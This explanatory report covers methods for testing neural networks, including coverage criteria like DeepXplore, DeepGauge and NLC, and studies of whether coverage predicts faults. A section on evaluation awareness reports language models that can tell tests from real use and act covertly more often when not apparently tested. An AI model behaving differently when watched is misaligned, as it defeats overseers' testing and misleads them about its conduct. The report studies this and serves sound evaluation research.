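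Suppose researchers find a neuron that makes the network use the masculine form, and it is active whenever the sentence is about a doctor. If all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron might represent either "doctor" or "male". Only "doctor" would be evidence of bias. To tell which it represents, the researchers need sentences unlike the training data, such as one about a doctor who is a woman.

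Lee and colleagues set three conditions that an explanation must meet before anybody relies on it in this way:

- **Falsifiable.** Some test or intervention could show that the explanation is wrong.
- **Reproducible.** The method finds the same mechanism each time, and the explanation still holds for inputs unlike those that suggested it.
- **Predictive.** It says in advance how the model will behave in cases that nobody has tried.

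Lee and colleagues judged four common families of methods against these conditions and found that none met all three. Sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility. In one case, researchers used chat conversations to find a feature connected with refusing requests, but it did not work as expected on ordinary web text. Models that must first predict concepts chosen by experts, and then base their answer on those concepts, met the falsifiability condition. In one study, experts' corrections improved such a model's assessments of arthritis in knee X-rays. But experts have to define the concepts for each task, and Lee and colleagues judged that these models did not meet the predictiveness condition.

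The paper argues for a research programme and does not report an experiment. Its conditions also make explanations depend on ordinary testing, because researchers can confirm a prediction about untried inputs only by trying some of them. A tester without an explanation could still look for the bias by translating hundreds of sentences about different professions. A reliable explanation would reduce the number of sentences needed and might reveal the bias in a single one. The developers would still have to decide whether the bias was acceptable.

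### Models that distinguish tests from ordinary use

Every method of testing relies on a system behaving in use as it does under test. Language models can break this assumption, because many of them can tell the two situations apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the activations of six models could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in every model, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the activations contain this information, but not that it affects what the models do.

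*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites more direct evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Their researchers found that a model behaved covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. A good result on the original test could therefore have made the model look better behaved than it would be in use. Tests can also make a model look worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because its actions there have no real consequences.

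The effect is not universal. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Sheshadri and other researchers, who tested whether 25 models complied with requests to a different extent when they could infer that someone was observing them. The difference was greater than 1% in only five models. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' written remarks about being in a test had a limited effect on their behaviour.

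Where the effect does occur, running more tests of the same kind will not help. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations but never when a prompt looks like a test. It will pass all the artificial tests, whether there are 3,000 or 3 million. In one sense this is a data problem, because the tests don't represent ordinary use, and testers could try using real conversations instead. But they cannot easily tell whether a test is realistic enough without knowing which cues the model responds to. An ordinary program can also contain an instruction to behave differently during a test, but a tester who reads the code can find that instruction.

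Access to a model's internals allows some tests that are impossible with inputs and outputs alone. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, researchers changed the signals associated with evaluation awareness by altering activations. A tester could use this technique to weaken the signal and check whether the model's behaviour gets worse. But the researchers also found that the term covers several abilities, so a tester who suppresses one may leave another intact.

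## How was white-box testing carried over to neural networks?

White-box testers of ordinary software use coverage to find code their tests haven't run, then look for inputs that would run it. In 2017 researchers began adapting the idea to neural networks. They could do this without understanding how a network works, because anyone with a copy of it can record which neurons respond to an input.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) showed that code coverage reveals little about a network. For most of the networks tested, one random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Ten random inputs ran all the code of all 15 networks but activated between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons.

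They compared inactive neurons to lines of code that no test has run. Suppose a program fails only when a 32-bit number in its input has one particular value. A random test has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering it, but a coverage report would show the tester that a line has never run. Their example for networks is a classifier that tells cars from faces, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to the colour red. If the network mistakes a clown with a red nose for a car, ordinary tests will probably miss the fault, because few test images contain a red nose.

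### Counting active neurons

Let N be the set of neurons in a network, T a set of tests and out(n, x) the activation of neuron n for input x. For a chosen threshold t, neuron coverage is

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

A network with three neurons, p, q and r, is enough to show how this works. It takes two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.25.

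| Input (a, b) | p = max(0, a − b) | q = max(0, b − a) | r = max(0, a + b − 1) | Neuron coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Three tests reach full coverage, but nobody has judged a single output. The network could be wrong on all three inputs.

The criterion also counts each neuron separately. In the clown example, if a red car activates the "red" neuron and an ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron, both count as covered even though no test has activated them together.

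Pei and colleagues admit that the comparison with lines of code is loose, since a network has no explicit branches and every neuron computes something for every input. They argue that a neuron with a low activation has little influence on later layers, and one with an activation of zero has none. They also compared pairs of handwritten digits in a network with 268 neurons, of which each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. Pei and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage can estimate how many of a network's rules the tests have used. The experiment shows that activations depend on the kind of input, but not that each neuron corresponds to a rule, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

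The tester also has to choose the threshold. Statement coverage needs no such choice, because a line either runs or it doesn't. Pei and colleagues used 0.75 when they compared neuron coverage with code coverage. They first rescaled each layer's activations to between 0 and 1 where layers had different ranges. After rescaling, whether a neuron counts as active depends partly on the other neurons in its layer.

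### Searching for disagreement

Neuron coverage can show which neurons the tests have missed, but a tester still needs new inputs and an oracle. Pei and colleagues wrote a program, also called DeepXplore, that supplies both. Its oracle comes from differential testing, an established technique in which testers give the same input to several programs, such as compilers or PDF viewers, that should do the same job. If two classifiers give different labels to a picture that has only one right label, at least one of them is wrong, so testers can detect the error without labelling the picture themselves.

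DeepXplore starts with an unlabelled input, called a seed, to which all the networks give the same label c. It then works as follows:

1. It chooses one network at random, and a neuron that no test has activated yet.
2. It calculates how to change the input so that the chosen network becomes less confident of label c, the other networks stay confident, and the neuron's activation rises.
3. It adjusts this change to satisfy constraints that keep the input realistic.
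4. It changes the input by a small step and runs the networks again.
5. If the chosen network now gives a different label from the others, it saves the input and records which neurons were active. Otherwise it takes another step.

The program then moves on to the next seed, and continues until the tests reach the desired neuron coverage.

Step 2 combines two aims in one formula. Let Fₖ(x)[c] be network k's score for label c, let j be the chosen network, and let fₙ(x) be the activation of the chosen neuron. DeepXplore tries to increase

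Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x)

The constant λ₁ weights the chosen network's score, and λ₂ weights the neuron's activation. Suppose λ₁ is 1, λ₂ is 0.1, three networks each give "car" a score of 0.9, and the neuron's activation is 0. The total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. If darkening the picture lowers the chosen network's score to 0.3 and raises the neuron's activation to 1, the total becomes 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.6.

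DeepXplore finds a suitable change to the input by gradient ascent. The gradient of the total with respect to the input shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the total, and how quickly. Training uses similar calculations to change the weights, but DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and changes the input instead.

In this respect a network is easier to search than an ordinary program. The bus fare program charges 5 for every age from twelve upwards, so knowing the fare at forty doesn't help a search find the age at which the price changes. A network's scores usually change gradually, so a search can use the gradient to decide how to change the input, even though nobody knows what the neurons represent.

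The constraints depend on the task. For images, DeepXplore could make all pixels lighter or darker by the same amount, cover part of the picture with a small rectangle, or add tiny black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. To keep Android apps working, it could only add entries to the manifest, a file that lists an app's components and permissions.

### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to test three networks for each of five tasks: reading digits, recognising photographs, steering a car, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting malicious Android apps. Using 2,000 seed inputs in each run, it found between 789 and 2,000 inputs per network that made the networks disagree. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on a picture of a road, but turned right, towards the guardrail, when the same picture was slightly darker. On a laptop, DeepXplore found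 the first disagreement in less than a second for digits and in six to eight seconds for Android apps.

DeepXplore's tests covered 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. This comparison favours DeepXplore, because it was the only one of the three methods designed to raise neuron coverage.

To measure the effect of the formula's coverage term, the researchers ran the program on digits with λ₂ set to 1 and to 0, repeating the comparison three times. Including neuron coverage raised the coverage reached by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. But the generated images differed from their seeds by up to 30% more, which Pei and colleagues interpreted as greater diversity. This is weak evidence of diversity because their measure compares each image with its seed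 and not with the other generated images, so darkening every picture more strongly would also raise it.

The researchers also used the disagreements to repair networks. They added 100 generated digits to the 60,000 training images, labelled them by majority vote among the networks, and continued training. Average accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial images.

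In another experiment they traced a fault to the training data. They relabelled 30% of the nines as ones, trained a network on the result, and generated images that this network classified as ones and a correctly trained network classified as nines. They then searched for the training images most similar to the generated ones, which identified 95.6% of the wrong labels. To repeat this, a tester would need a network without the fault.

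Differential testing finds nothing if all the networks make the same mistake. Pei and colleagues considered this unlikely because developers usually build and train their networks independently. But independent design does not help much when the fault lies in shared data. Several networks trained on the same chest scans could all learn to recognise children instead of the absence of Covid-19, and their outputs would then match.

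The method also works badly on networks that are almost identical. DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps when the training sets of two digit-reading networks differed by a single image, and needed 616 steps on average to find one when they differed by 100 images.

### Dividing each neuron's range

Researchers soon proposed finer criteria, partly because neuron coverage can be easy to achieve. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that a tenth of the standard test set was enough to bring one digit-reading network to its highest neuron coverage. A tester using coverage to decide when to stop would have had no reason to run the other 9,000 images.

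DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, uses several levels of neuron activity instead of just active and inactive. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), testers first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation. To calculate k-multisection neuron coverage, they divide each neuron's range into k equal sections and count how many sections the tests reach.

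Suppose p, q and r each range from 0 to 1 on the training data, and testers divide each range into four sections, making twelve in total. The inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) produce only activations of 0 and 1, so they reach only the lowest and highest sections of each neuron's range. They achieve 100% neuron coverage but reach only six of the twelve sections, or 50%. The inputs (1, 0.4), (1, 0.6), (0.4, 1) and (0.6, 1) can reach the other six.

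DeepGauge also has criteria for activations outside the recorded range. Neuron boundary coverage counts the regions below each neuron's minimum and above its maximum that the tests reach, while strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above the maximum. Both resemble boundary value analysis, but the boundaries come from the training data instead of a specification, so they don't indicate what the network should do.

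Some of these regions may be impossible to reach. If p's lowest recorded activation is 0, no input can produce a lower one, because max(0, a − b) is never negative. If the same is true of every neuron, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%.

Other criteria apply to whole layers. Top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. A related criterion counts the combinations of top-k neurons across layers, so it could register a test that activates the "red" and "nose" neurons together for the first time. DeepCT, proposed in 2019, borrows from combinatorial testing, in which testers of ordinary software try combinations of settings instead of one setting at a time. It counts the combinations of neuron states within a layer that the tests have produced.

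### Conditions that change a decision

Another criterion comes from software in which failures could be dangerous. Suppose the bus company also lets holders of a pass travel free, and the program contains the line

```
if age < 12 or has_pass:
```

Two tests, a child without a pass and an adult without a pass, are enough for branch coverage, since the child travels free and the adult pays. But they don't check whether having a pass changes the fare. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision on its own. Adding an adult with a pass meets this requirement, because the two adult tests differ only in the pass and give different fares.

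Sun and other researchers adapted MC/DC to neural networks by treating the neurons in one layer as conditions and each neuron in the next layer as a decision. A pair of inputs covers the connection from neuron i to neuron j if

- the activation of i changes between the two inputs,
- the activation of j changes too, and
- no other neuron in i's layer changes.

Suppose the three-neuron example has another neuron, s = max(0, p + q − r), in the next layer. For the input (0.5, 0.5), p, q, r and s are all zero. The input (1, 0) raises p and s to 1 while q and r stay at zero, so this pair of inputs covers the connection from p to s. To cover the connection from r to s, a tester could use (0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5). Between these inputs, p stays at 0.5 and q at 0, but r rises from 0 to 0.5 and s falls from 0.5 to 0.

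A change can be a sign change, in which a neuron switches between active and inactive, or a value change, in which its activation changes by a chosen amount. Testers can apply either kind to the condition and either to the decision, so the criterion has four versions. All four require far more tests than neuron coverage. Between two layers of 200 neurons, the size used in several of DeepXplore's malware detectors, there are 200 × 200 = 40,000 connections to cover. To make the criterion practical for larger networks, Usman and colleagues applied it to groups of neurons instead of single ones.

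They also measured how the standard test sets for several networks score on different criteria. LeNet-5 reads handwritten digits and ResNet20 recognises small photographs.

| Criterion | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 96.1% | 100% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 67.1% | 14.0% |
| k-multisection, 10 sections | 90.7% | 98.8% |
| k-multisection, 1,000 sections | 59.1% | 71.2% |
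| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| MC/DC, sign changes only | 10.6% | 24.7% |
| MC/DC, value changes only | 15.2% | 99.6% |

Each column describes one network and one set of 10,000 images. A tester could call ResNet20's test set complete or badly inadequate, depending on the threshold they chose.

Usman and colleagues explain that the boundary scores are low because the test images closely resemble the training images, so few of them produce activations outside the recorded range. A test set can therefore be a representative sample, good for estimating accuracy, and still score close to zero on this criterion. Raising the score requires unusual inputs, which would make the sample less representative.

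### Solving for the next input

Concolic testing is an established way to generate tests for ordinary software. The tester runs a program on an actual input and records the condition behind every branch the program takes. The tester then reverses one of these conditions, and a solver looks for an input that satisfies the new set. For example, running the original bus fare program with age 8 gives the condition "age < 12". Reversing it gives "age ≥ 12", and the solver might return 12, the age at which the program fails.

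A similar search works on a small network, because each neuron with the function max(0, z) is either active or inactive. For the input (1, 0), the conditions are a − b > 0, b − a ≤ 0 and a + b − 1 ≤ 0. To activate r beyond the threshold of 0.25 while keeping p active, the solver needs an input with

a + b − 1 > 0.25 and a − b > 0

and (1, 0.5) is one solution. Reluplex relied on the same property of these neurons to prove rules about collision avoidance, but concolic testing only has to find individual inputs.

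Usman and colleagues mention a 2018 concolic tester for neural networks that aimed at MC/DC. The technique becomes hard to use as networks grow. The bus fare program has one condition, while a network with 300 such neurons has 300 conditions to evaluate for every input. Guo and colleagues add that large models are difficult to encode because networks lack the explicit control flow that these solvers normally work from.

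### Keeping the inputs that do something new

A fuzzer tests a program without solving equations, by making many small, often random, changes to existing inputs and running the program on the results. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an altered input for further changes if it reached code that no earlier input had reached. Over many rounds, the fuzzer can reach parts of a program that a single random change would be unlikely to reach.

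To fuzz a neural network, researchers had to decide when an input counts as reaching something new. TensorFuzz (2019) compares a layer's activations with those from earlier inputs and keeps the new input if the distance to the nearest earlier activations exceeds a threshold. In the three-neuron example, the input (1, 0) produces the activations (1, 0, 0). Changing the input to (0.9, 0) gives (0.9, 0, 0), which is 0.1 away. With a threshold of 0.5, the fuzzer would discard this input but keep (0.4, 0), whose activations are 0.6 away from the original ones.

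DeepHunter, from the same year, alters pictures with changes such as rotation, blurring, or adjustments to brightness or contrast. It prioritizes inputs it has altered less often. It also limits how many pixels can change and by how much, so that the original label should still be correct. If the network gives the altered picture a different label, DeepHunter reports a failure. This oracle is a metamorphic relation, and it depends on the assumption that the changes don't affect the right answer.

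A meaningless pattern may produce new activations, so a fuzzer guided by coverage alone could keep unrecognisable pictures. Guo and colleagues describe several fuzzers that therefore keep an altered picture only if it produces new activations and is close enough to the original.

These fuzzers use activations to decide which inputs to keep but, unlike DeepXplore, don't need gradients to decide how to change them. This makes fuzzing easier to apply to inputs that cannot change by tiny amounts. CoCoFuzzing, for example, tests models that summarise computer programs. It renames variables or adds statements that never run, so the program still does the same thing.

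### Comparing a test with the training data

Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, measures how much a network's activations for a test input differ from those for the training inputs. It has no close counterpart in ordinary testing, because ordinary programs have no training data. The idea, according to Guo and colleagues, is that a good set of tests should range from inputs similar to the training data to inputs very different from it.

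There are several ways to measure surprise. Some versions estimate how likely the new activations are, given those seen in training, and others calculate distances. In a simple version based on distance, suppose the training data consist of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which produce the activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The surprise of a test is then the distance from its activations to the nearer of these:

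- (0.9, 0) produces (0.9, 0, 0), so its surprise is 0.1.
- (1, 1) produces (0, 0, 1), so its surprise is √2, or about 1.41.

To turn these values into surprise coverage, testers choose an upper limit and divide the range below it into equal sections. With a limit of 2 and four sections, the two tests reach the first and third sections, so coverage is 50%.

The measure indicates how unfamiliar an input is to the network, but not why. A photograph taken in fog, a kind of vehicle missing from the training data and a meaningless scribble could all score highly. Gaps in the training data also affect the score. If the pedestrian detector's training images include hardly any wheelchair users, an image of one may score highly, which would help a tester find the fault. But if a wheelchair produces activations similar to those for street furniture in the training images, the score may be low.

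### Paths through a network

Path coverage for ordinary software requires tests to follow every route through a program's branches. It is much stricter than branch coverage, since a program with 20 independent decisions in a row has more than a million paths. Some researchers adapted it directly by treating a sequence of active and inactive neurons across layers as a path. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) objected in *NPC* that the connection between such criteria and a network's decisions was unclear, so testers could not tell whether activating one more neuron made the network decide in a new way.

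They tried to include only the neurons that matter for each decision. To find them, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's score for its chosen label and divides that score among the neurons of the previous layer according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels, and the shares in every layer add up to the original score. A positive share means the neuron supported the label, and a negative share means the neuron counted against it.

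Xie and colleagues then select the neurons with the largest shares until the sum of those shares exceeds a chosen fraction α of the score. Suppose the score is 10 and four neurons have shares of 6, 3, 2 and −1. With α = 0.8, the sum must exceed 8, so they select the neurons with shares of 6 and 3. They repeat this in every layer, and the selected neurons form the "critical decision path" for that input.

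The next step is to build a map of the paths the network uses. Xie and colleagues extract the path for every training input, sort the paths for each predicted label into groups, and merge each group into one typical path. One group might consist mainly of yellow cats and another of brown cats. To assess a new input, they compare its path with each typical path for the label it received. In each layer, the similarity between the new input's selected neurons A and the typical path's neurons B is

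J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the new path uses neurons 1 and 2 and the typical path uses neurons 2, 3 and 4, they share one of the four neurons used, so J is 0.25. Testers divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal sections and count the sections their tests reach, separately for every layer and typical path. With ten labels, four groups per label, five layers and 200 sections, they would have 10 × 4 × 5 × 200 = 40,000 sections to cover. A second version of the criterion compares the activations along the path instead of which neurons are on it.

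The researchers tested whether the selected neurons mattered by setting their outputs to zero. For a network that recognises small photographs, with α = 0.8, the paths contained on average 13.3% of the neurons in each layer. Switching these off changed the predicted label for 100% of the training images, while switching off all the other neurons changed it for only 1.5%. The separation was less clear for a network trained on ten categories of larger photographs, where the paths contained 51.9% of the neurons and switching off the rest changed 13.9% of the labels.

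This is good evidence that the method finds the neurons on which a decision depends. The method doesn't explain what those neurons respond to, so the network is still opaque in that respect. If a coverage report for the bus fare program shows that the line "fare = 0" has never run, a tester can read the condition above it and test the fare for a young child. But a tester who learns that no test has reached section 37 for layer four of a typical path for cats has no idea which picture of a cat to look for.

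### Measuring spread instead of counting

Most of these criteria require testers to choose settings, such as a threshold, a number of sections or a value for α. Yuan and colleagues proposed NeuraL Coverage (NLC) in 2023 to avoid this. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that Yuan and colleagues began with eight requirements for a good criterion. For instance, it should use neurons' exact activations without dividing them into sections, account for how neurons in a layer vary together, and have no settings for the tester to choose.

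NLC measures how widely the activations spread over a set of tests. Let oᵢ be the activation of neuron i, and let E stand for the average over the tests. The covariance of neurons i and j is

cov(i, j) = E[(oᵢ − E[oᵢ])(oⱼ − E[oⱼ])]

It is positive if the two activations tend to rise together, negative if one tends to rise when the other falls, and equal to the variance if i and j are the same neuron. For a layer l with m neurons, NLC adds up the absolute values of all the covariances and divides by their number:

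NLCₗ = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

The score for the whole network is the sum over its layers.

In the three-neuron example, the tests (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) each fully activate one neuron and leave the others at zero. Every neuron has an average activation of 1/3 and a variance of 2/9. Each of the six covariances between different neurons is −1/9. The score for the layer is therefore

(3 × 2/9 + 6 × 1/9) / 9 = 4/27 ≈ 0.15

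The score would be 0 with only the input (1, 0), because a single test has no spread, and about 0.11 with both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The NLC score depends on the scale of the activations. If every neuron's activation doubled, the score would quadruple, although the tests would be no more thorough. A tester can use NLC to compare sets of tests for one network, but the score is not a percentage, so the tester cannot tell from a score of 0.15 how much remains untested.

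### A field built on small image classifiers

Guo and colleagues found 89 papers on coverage-guided testing of neural networks, published between October 2017 and April 2025. They divide the coverage criteria into three types by the access a tester needs. The criteria they call grey-box, which use activations but not weights or gradients, make up 73.4%. Another 13.9% require full access, and the remaining 12.7% use only inputs and outputs. White-box testing usually means any testing that uses a system's internals, so 87.3% of the criteria are white-box by that definition.

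Researchers have mostly tried these methods on a few well-known image datasets. Handwritten digits from MNIST appear in 64 of the 89 papers, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 in 48. The most common networks are from the LeNet family, used in 50 papers. The three LeNet networks in DeepXplore's experiments have only 52, 148 and 268 neurons.

The number of papers fell slightly in 2021, when researchers began to doubt whether the existing criteria were reliable, and grew again from 2022. Many of the later criteria are meant to follow a network's decisions more closely, as path coverage does. Others suit particular designs, such as networks that process sequences or learn by trial and error.

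Some researchers use coverage to reduce the number of test inputs that need labels, rather than to generate new ones. DeepReduce, for example, looks for the smallest subset of a test set that reaches the same neuron coverage as the whole, then adds inputs until the network's outputs on the subset have about the same distribution as on the full set. The second step is necessary because matching coverage doesn't make a sample representative. In the three-neuron example, three inputs match the coverage of any larger set, but they would be a poor basis for estimating accuracy.

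Guo and colleagues list only one criterion designed specifically for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. This criterion, MNCOVER (2022), records which ranges of values the tests reach in the model's representations of words and in its attention weights, which determine how strongly each word influences the processing of the others. Guo and colleagues also note that coverage research rarely deals with models that generate text or images. Their search ended in April 2025 and included unreviewed papers only if they had at least ten citations, so it probably missed some recent work on language models.

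## Does neuron coverage show whether a test set is good?

If neuron coverage works as an adequacy criterion, tests with higher coverage should be more likely to expose a network's faults. Pei and colleagues assumed this when they proposed the measure in 2017, but their experiment gave it little support, since DeepXplore found fewer disagreements between networks when it also tried to raise coverage. Other researchers began to examine the assumption in 2019. To judge a test set separately from its coverage, most used the number of wrong outputs it produces, the robustness of the network after retraining on it, or the variety of its inputs.

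### Natural mistakes

Li, Cao and two co-authors published one of the first critiques in 2019. They looked at natural inputs, which nobody had altered to fool the network, and found no correlation between the number of misclassified inputs in a test set and the set's coverage, according to Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*

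Li and his co-authors argued that coverage criteria may be too coarse to find adversarial examples and too fine to find natural mistakes. Adversarial examples are so widespread that a given section of a neuron's range probably contains some of them alongside many harmless inputs. One harmless input covers the section, so a tester can cover it without finding the adversarial examples. Natural mistakes are so rare that most sections contain none, and a tester can cover many more sections without finding a wrong output.

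### A hundred networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied whether coverage correlates with resistance to adversarial examples. They trained 25 networks to recognise handwritten digits or small photographs, and generated adversarial examples for each one with three methods. They then retrained each network three times, adding the examples from a different method each time, giving 100 networks in total.

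For each network, they measured two kinds of robustness and eight kinds of coverage on the standard test images. One of the robustness measures was the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an input can change before the network's label might change.

To compare coverage with robustness, they used Kendall's τ, which considers every possible pair of networks. A pair is concordant if the network with higher coverage is also the more robust one, and discordant if it is the less robust one. If there are no ties,

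τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

For neuron coverage and the CLEVER score, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29, which means the network with higher coverage was more robust in only about 36% to 42% of pairs. Most other kinds of coverage had either no significant relationship with robustness or a weak negative one. The only exception was a weak positive relationship for strong neuron activation coverage on the photographs.

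This comparison is poor evidence about test sets, because Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every network trained on the same kind of picture. A tester usually has one network and wants to compare test sets. One network could score higher than another simply because its neurons are easier to activate.

Their second comparison is closer to the tester's problem. They added each set of adversarial examples to the test images, recorded how much coverage rose, and checked whether a larger rise went with a larger gain in robustness after retraining. They found no such relationship for any criterion. The only significant result was negative, for top-k neuron coverage on the photographs.

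Dong and colleagues suggest that retraining may be part of the explanation. When a programmer fixes a fault that a test exposed in an ordinary program, the program improves in that respect. A retrained network may differ so much from the original that it is effectively a new one, and the tests that exposed the old network's failures don't guarantee that the new one is more robust.

They also found that neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage and surprise adequacy all correlated positively with one another. Good scores on several of these criteria are therefore weaker evidence than the number of scores suggests.

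### Raising coverage on purpose

Another approach is to generate tests with and without a coverage target and compare the results. Harel-Canada and colleagues did this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took an established method of generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards higher neuron coverage, much as DeepXplore does. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the extra term made the method worse at producing adversarial examples.

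Kim and colleagues add that the inputs could look less natural. Harel-Canada and colleagues also reported that the network's outputs became more biased towards particular labels. A tester who aimed for high coverage could therefore find fewer failures and end up with stranger images that test some labels much more than others.

Yang and colleagues repeated and extended a 2020 study by Yan and others, using four image datasets. They ran DeepHunter, the fuzzer that rotates, blurs and otherwise alters images, on the training data. They kept each altered image that raised coverage and that the network got wrong. They added these images to the training data in several stages and retrained the network after each stage. None of their measures of the network's quality improved steadily as coverage rose.

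For a more direct comparison, they then retrained networks on two kinds of altered image. The network had misclassified both kinds, but only one kind had raised coverage. If covering new neurons makes a test more valuable, the images that raised coverage should have produced better networks. The differences were not significant on any of eleven measures of quality, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. A real difference could still have gone undetected, since two of the p-values were fairly close to the usual limit of 0.05, but the experiment gives testers no reason to prefer images that raise coverage.

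Methods that use gradients to look directly for wrong outputs produced significantly more failures than DeepHunter. But retraining on their adversarial examples did not repair the failures DeepHunter found, and accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell. A tester may therefore want to use both. This result supports altering images in a variety of ways, but it isn't evidence that coverage helps, because DeepHunter chooses its alterations at random and uses coverage only to decide which results to keep.

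Most of these experiments used small pictures of single objects. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried a task much closer to the pedestrian detector's, finding people in photographs of crowds. They trained a detector on about 10,000 photographs and used another 5,000 to look for failures. An altered photograph counted as a failure if the detector's score on it fell below a chosen fraction of its score on the original. They ran the search with and without requiring the altered photograph to raise coverage too.

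The search found several thousand failures. Retraining on them improved the detector's score by an average of 26% to 64% relative to its earlier score, depending on the kind of robustness. But Pavlitskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the coverage requirement contributed to the improvement.

### Better criteria as a reply

These results might mean only that the early criteria were crude, as Xie and colleagues argued in 2022. They accepted that earlier studies had found no correlation between coverage and defects, and argued that a criterion should follow the neurons on which a decision depends. They reported that their path coverage responded to both natural mistakes and adversarial examples, and correlated strongly with how evenly the network's outputs were spread across the labels. These results from the criterion's inventors are encouraging, but an even spread of labels shows only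 that the tests are varied, which doesn't establish whether they find faults.

Yuan and colleagues replied similarly in 2023 with NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely activations spread. They argued that coverage values from different criteria cannot be compared directly because each criterion uses its own scale. They therefore decided in advance how certain test sets should rank and checked which criteria put them in that order.

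For variety, they started with 10,000 real test images. They then made 10,000 noisy copies of 100 of these, and did the same again to make 100,000 copies. They expected the real images to score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest.

In the test for faults, Yuan and colleagues expected adversarial examples to score higher than ordinary test images, and they did on many existing criteria. The researchers then altered 1,000 test images with the same kind of attack, keeping only alterations that left the network's output unchanged. They expected this set to score lower than the 10,000 original images, because it was a tenth of the size and produced no new wrong outputs. Only NLC scored it lower. They concluded that the other criteria had given adversarial examples higher scores because the alterations were unfamiliar, not because they caused errors.

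This test was valuable because it separated the effect of altering an image from the effect of fooling the network. It also cast doubt on earlier claims that a criterion could detect faults, which were based on its score rising on adversarial examples.

### A score that can fall as tests are added

Kim and colleagues question both NLC and the rankings used to evaluate it. Their first objection concerns what happens when a tester adds more tests. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The average is 0, so the variance, which is the NLC score for a single neuron, is

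(10² + 10²) / 2 = 100

The tester then adds two more tests, with activations of +5 and −5. The average is still 0, but the variance falls:

(10² + 10² + 5² + 5²) / 4 = 62.5

The four tests include the original two, so they are at least as thorough. They might be better if the new inputs lie close to a point where the network's output changes. Adding tests cannot lower statement coverage, because a line that one test has run stays covered. It cannot lower neuron coverage either, because that metric only records whether each neuron has ever exceeded its threshold.

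Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and proposed updating the score only when it increases. In the example, NLC would then ignore the tests at +5 and −5, and the score would stay at 100. But if the tester runs those two first, NLC keeps them, because they raise the variance from 0 to 25. It also keeps the tests at +10 and −10, which raise the variance to 62.5. The final score is 62.5 instead of 100, although the four tests are the same.

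To check whether this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues ran the standard test images through three networks for each of two image collections, in 20 different shuffled orders. The lowest score was up to 4.2% below the highest for small photographs and up to 10.4% below it for ImageNet. A developer comparing two test sets could mistake a difference of this size for an improvement.

When coverage is added up across layers, one layer can also dominate the total. In the networks that Kim and colleagues tested, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the score, so a tester could explore the earlier layers much more thoroughly and hardly change the result. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, as code coverage tools do for each file, although one test set may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

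The score for a single layer also discards information about how its neurons vary together. Suppose three neurons each have a variance of 4. In one test set, the first neuron has a covariance of 1 with the second, and the second has a covariance of 1 with the third. In another, only the first and third vary together, with a covariance of 2. NLC adds the variances and counts each covariance twice, so both test sets have a sum of 12 + 4 = 16 and get the same score.

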